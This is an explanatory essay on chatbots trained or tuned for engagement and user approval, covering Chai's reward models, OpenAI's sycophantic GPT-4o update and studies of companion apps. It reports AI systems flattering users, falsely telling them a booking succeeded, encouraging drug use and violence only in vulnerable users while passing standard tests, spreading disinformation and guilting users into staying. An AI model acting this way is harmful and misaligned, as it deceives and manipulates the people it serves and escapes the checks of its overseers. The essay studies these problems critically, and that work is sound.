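Chai, an app for chatting with characters who act as friends, mentors or fictional figures, published an early attempt to optimise directly for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a language model on novels and had it write four candidate replies to each message. A small reward model then picked the one to send. The researchers did not retrain the language model on users' behaviour.

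The simplest reward model predicted whether the user would send another message. Trained on 12 million examples, it made conversations about 51% longer. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without requesting a new one. In a 30-day test on new users, the researchers compared three reward models with a chatbot that had none.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
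|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back. One possible reason is that the target for longer conversations counts the last reply before someone leaves as a failure, even if the person left satisfied. Records from Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot, show a similar conflict. According to *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), people who had very long sessions with Zo had fewer sessions overall, though this correlation doesn't show that the long sessions drove them away.

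Irvine and colleagues treated longer conversations and return visits as signs that users were enjoying themselves. Their experiment shows that a company can substantially increase engagement with a chatbot, but they did not measure whether the increase left users better off.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user approval affecting a major chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

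OpenAI's standard tests of the new model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no launch test for it. Managers therefore had to weigh favourable test results against a few people's impressions, and they went with the test results.

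OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. By Sunday the company had decided the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It also presented thumbs-up data as a normal part of training. In a second account three days later, OpenAI disclosed that the update had introduced an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up data, a change the first account had not mentioned. The two accounts are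 compatible if OpenAI had already used such feedback in other ways.

In the second account, OpenAI also described the launch as "the wrong call". It promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. This amounts to a new guardrail that can rest on testers' judgement as well as on a metric.

*The New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, reported that the company had tested a handful of candidate updates. According to four employees, users preferred the replies from one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user.

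Their report conflicts with OpenAI's on one important point. OpenAI said that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, managers had a more specific warning than OpenAI's account suggests.

None of this indicates that anyone at OpenAI set out to build a flattering model. The company had a written aim but no launch test for it, and its measurements of approval and return visits favoured a model that went against that aim. OpenAI launched on the basis of those measurements, as critics of engagement-optimised design would predict. The withdrawal counts against the strongest version of their claim, because within four days of release OpenAI gave up a model that had won its A/B test. But it did so after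 a public outcry, and a less obvious fault might have lasted much longer. The version it restored was also too sycophantic, going by chief executive Sam Altman's description of the latest updates.

### Usage goals at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a research organisation, and its staff did not always care how often people used its products. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it was controversial when the company hired a firm in early 2023 to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

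In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back more against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo included a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

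OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said the company was building ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals, and that it tracked return visits because they showed ChatGPT was useful. Mark Zuckerberg made nearly the same argument about time spent on Instagram. Both arguments are weak because people can keep using a product that doesn't serve them well. HH, for example, also brought people back, but OpenAI decided it was a mistake.

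The memo is evidence that the company made daily use a priority, because it set a 5% target for daily users when managers believed a safety improvement had made the product less attractive. A company could reach such a target without flattery, through better answers or a faster app. It is unclear from the published reporting whether the memo set a similar goal for users' well-being.

The same investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how many would have become ill anyway. OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. The estimate includes anyone who showed such signs, whether or not ChatGPT caused them.

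*Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, cites work by Moore and colleagues, who found that chatbots' endorsement of users' delusions correlated with longer conversations. The endorsement may have prolonged the conversations, or people with firmer delusions may have talked for longer and drawn more endorsement.

### What models learn from approval

Experimenters can't ethically train a chatbot to exploit vulnerable people, so some have used simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with a small, safety-trained Meta model. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

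In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so training produced a chatbot that falsely told them the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip. In a therapy-like setting, the chatbot came to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

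The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users easy to manipulate and included hints of this in their background descriptions. Training still taught the model to give harmful replies to that 2%, while nearly everyone else got appropriate advice. A company that checked 1,000 random conversations from such a system would expect to find only about 20 with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

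Common remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm. When another language model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the booking chatbot stopped lying about its success but more often steered people away from booking.

The researchers chose settings in which they expected these problems, and they call one setting, in which users enjoyed the results of harmful actions, unrealistic. Their experiments therefore can't show how often real training produces manipulation. They do show that feedback from a small group can be enough to produce it, and that a satisfactory average can hide what happens to that group.

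In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience instead of a single user. The models wrote social media posts about news articles, and 20 simulated readers chose between pairs of posts. Training rewarded the winning posts. The best version of Qwen then beat the original in about 57.5% of contests, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose by 189%.

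That percentage is less dramatic in absolute terms. The share rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about one extra false post in every 32. With Llama, the same method made posts more popular while disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so competing for attention didn't always make the models less truthful. But across all the tests, which also covered sales pitches and election messages, harmful content increased in nine out of ten comparisons, even though the models were prompted to stay truthful.

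In a check on one of the sales models, human readers preferred the trained version's pitches 56% of the time. The social media results come entirely from simulated readers, who may respond to exaggeration differently from people.

### Apps that delay goodbyes

Companion apps sell friendship, romance or emotional support, so the moment when a user leaves matters commercially. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six of them. In 200 conversations per app, a language model posing as a user exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply used emotional pressure to keep the user there, for instance by saying it was too soon to go or by ignoring the goodbye.

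In five apps, 37% of the answers did so. The rate was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, had none. Chai had the lowest rate of the five even though it had published a method for lengthening conversations, so we can't tell which tactics a product will use from knowing that its company optimises for engagement.

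The researchers also tested whether the tactics work. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion's reply to the goodbye varied at random, and participants could leave or keep chatting.

| Companion's answer to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| A plea not to abandon it | 0.93 | 42 |
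| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| A demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |

Every tactic kept people longer than a polite farewell did. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages, but enjoyment did not explain the increase. Among a sample of people who replied, 75% repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite to the software. A dashboard would have counted all of these replies as engagement, including those sent out of anger or politeness.

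These tactics may not benefit companies in the long run. In a later experiment, people who encountered them were more likely to say they would stop using the app and speak badly of it, especially when the language was needy or coercive. A company that measured retention over several months might therefore drop them. The audit can't show that anyone designed the goodbyes to keep users talking. Role-play characters may produce clingy dialogue because the underlying models were trained on fiction, though a company that tracks session length has little reason to correct it.

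### Flattery and judgement

Sycophancy can affect people who show no sign of a crisis. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 language models endorsed users' reported actions 49% more often than people did, on average. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

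In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had set it to either endorse or disapprove of the user's actions. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also rated the replies as better and were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again.

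This is the clearest evidence that chatbot users may prefer replies that serve them, or the people around them, less well. A company that trained on those ratings would get more sycophancy. In another of the experiments, participants trusted a reply less when they thought it came from a machine than when they thought it came from a person, but the reply swayed their judgement just as much. Labelling the advice as AI-written would therefore probably not help much.

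The comparison has no neutral chatbot, because test readers often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical version making people more apologetic. The researchers also measured intentions after one conversation, so they don't know how many people made up with their friends or went back to the chatbot. Agreement is sometimes the right response, since someone who has been too hard on themselves may need to hear that they did nothing wrong.

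### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab of how talking to a chatbot affects people. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

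People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people at the end of the trial, after adjusting for their levels at the start. But the researchers didn't assign time at random, so increasingly lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more. They also had no comparison group without a chatbot. The average participant spent just over five minutes a day with ChatGPT and the heaviest user spent 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion chatbot for hours.

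People in the experiment who were randomly assigned the expressive voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, about 40% more than the 4.4 minutes spent by those assigned text. For a given amount of use, they were slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group, although this advantage faded among the heaviest users. A feature can therefore increase use without making these outcomes worse on average.

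*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion chatbots, separates risks that researchers have observed, such as emotional reliance among some heavy users, from those they infer from companies' incentives. It treats the inferred risks as hypotheses to test. This fairly describes the evidence on chatbots and loneliness, but the evidence that training on user approval can favour flattery is considerably stronger.

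### What the companies say they optimise for

AI companies learned from the criticism of social media, and several have publicly disowned its metrics. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertising in ChatGPT, it said it did not optimise for time spent. Anthropic went further in the constitution it published the same month, which sets out how its chatbot, Claude, should behave. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them, not because they feel compelled to. The company also said that Claude would not carry advertising.

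OpenAI's promise about time does not cover return visits. The Code Orange memo set a goal for daily users, which a company can pursue without measuring time spent. Instagram's staff similarly testified that they wanted more sessions from teenagers, not more time. Anthropic's standard covers both time and return visits, but it is harder for outsiders to check because usage data don't separate habit from value. The constitution is a stated aim, and judging its influence would require seeing Anthropic's reward signals and launch rules.

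OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) treats people's instructions as usually the clearest signal of what they value. As written, this favours stated preferences over revealed ones, though practice may differ. In April 2025, OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy but no test to enforce it.

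Chatbots and feeds have also become harder to tell apart. In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, and OpenAI launched Sora, an app that combined a video generator with a feed. OpenAI said that it was not optimising Sora's feed for time spent and would ask users about their well-being. A recommender that relies on uploads can only choose among existing videos, but such an app could in principle generate the video that a viewer is predicted to watch longest. Meta also began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see, which gives the company a reason to want people to talk to the assistant more, even if the assistant itself shows no ads.

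### Subscriptions, costs and finished tasks

Chatbot companies should have less financial reason than social networks to prolong use. A social network spends almost nothing to show one more post, and it can show an ad every few posts. Each chatbot reply uses expensive computing. If subscribers pay $20 a month and each reply costs the company one cent, it keeps $17 from someone who asks for 300 replies that month and $5 from someone who asks for 1,500. If both renew, the lighter user is more profitable.

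In Chai's experiments, choosing among 16 candidate replies instead of four made conversations about 14% longer. Irvine and colleagues stayed with four, partly because generating more candidates costs more and partly because users talked less when replies were slow.

A company that sells subscriptions needs people to renew, so it has a reason to care about habit and attachment even if it would prefer shorter conversations. Advertising would weaken its financial reason to keep conversations short. If each reply in the example carried an ad worth two cents, the company would make a cent on every extra message instead of losing one. The five companion apps allow a rough comparison. PolyBuzz and Talkie, which had the most manipulative goodbyes, both showed ads, but so did Chai, which had the fewest. With so few apps, differences in how companies build their characters could easily outweigh the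 effect of how they earn money.

Many people also use chatbots for tasks, so companies can measure success by whether the task gets done instead of by engagement. A programmer wants code that works, and a long conversation may mean the chatbot keeps getting it wrong, just as Bing's users searched more when its results were bad. A company that sells to programmers can run the code and reward the model when the code passes tests, whether or not the programmer enjoyed the exchange.

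Even when a task is well defined, companies have to check the result itself rather than rely on the user's reaction. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot trained on users' reactions came to report ticket bookings that it had not made. An engineer could fix that by rewarding confirmed bookings. An equivalent is much harder to find when someone asks whether they were wrong to shout at their sister, because the company will rarely learn how the quarrel ended. A thumbs up and a return visit may be all it can measure in such conversations.
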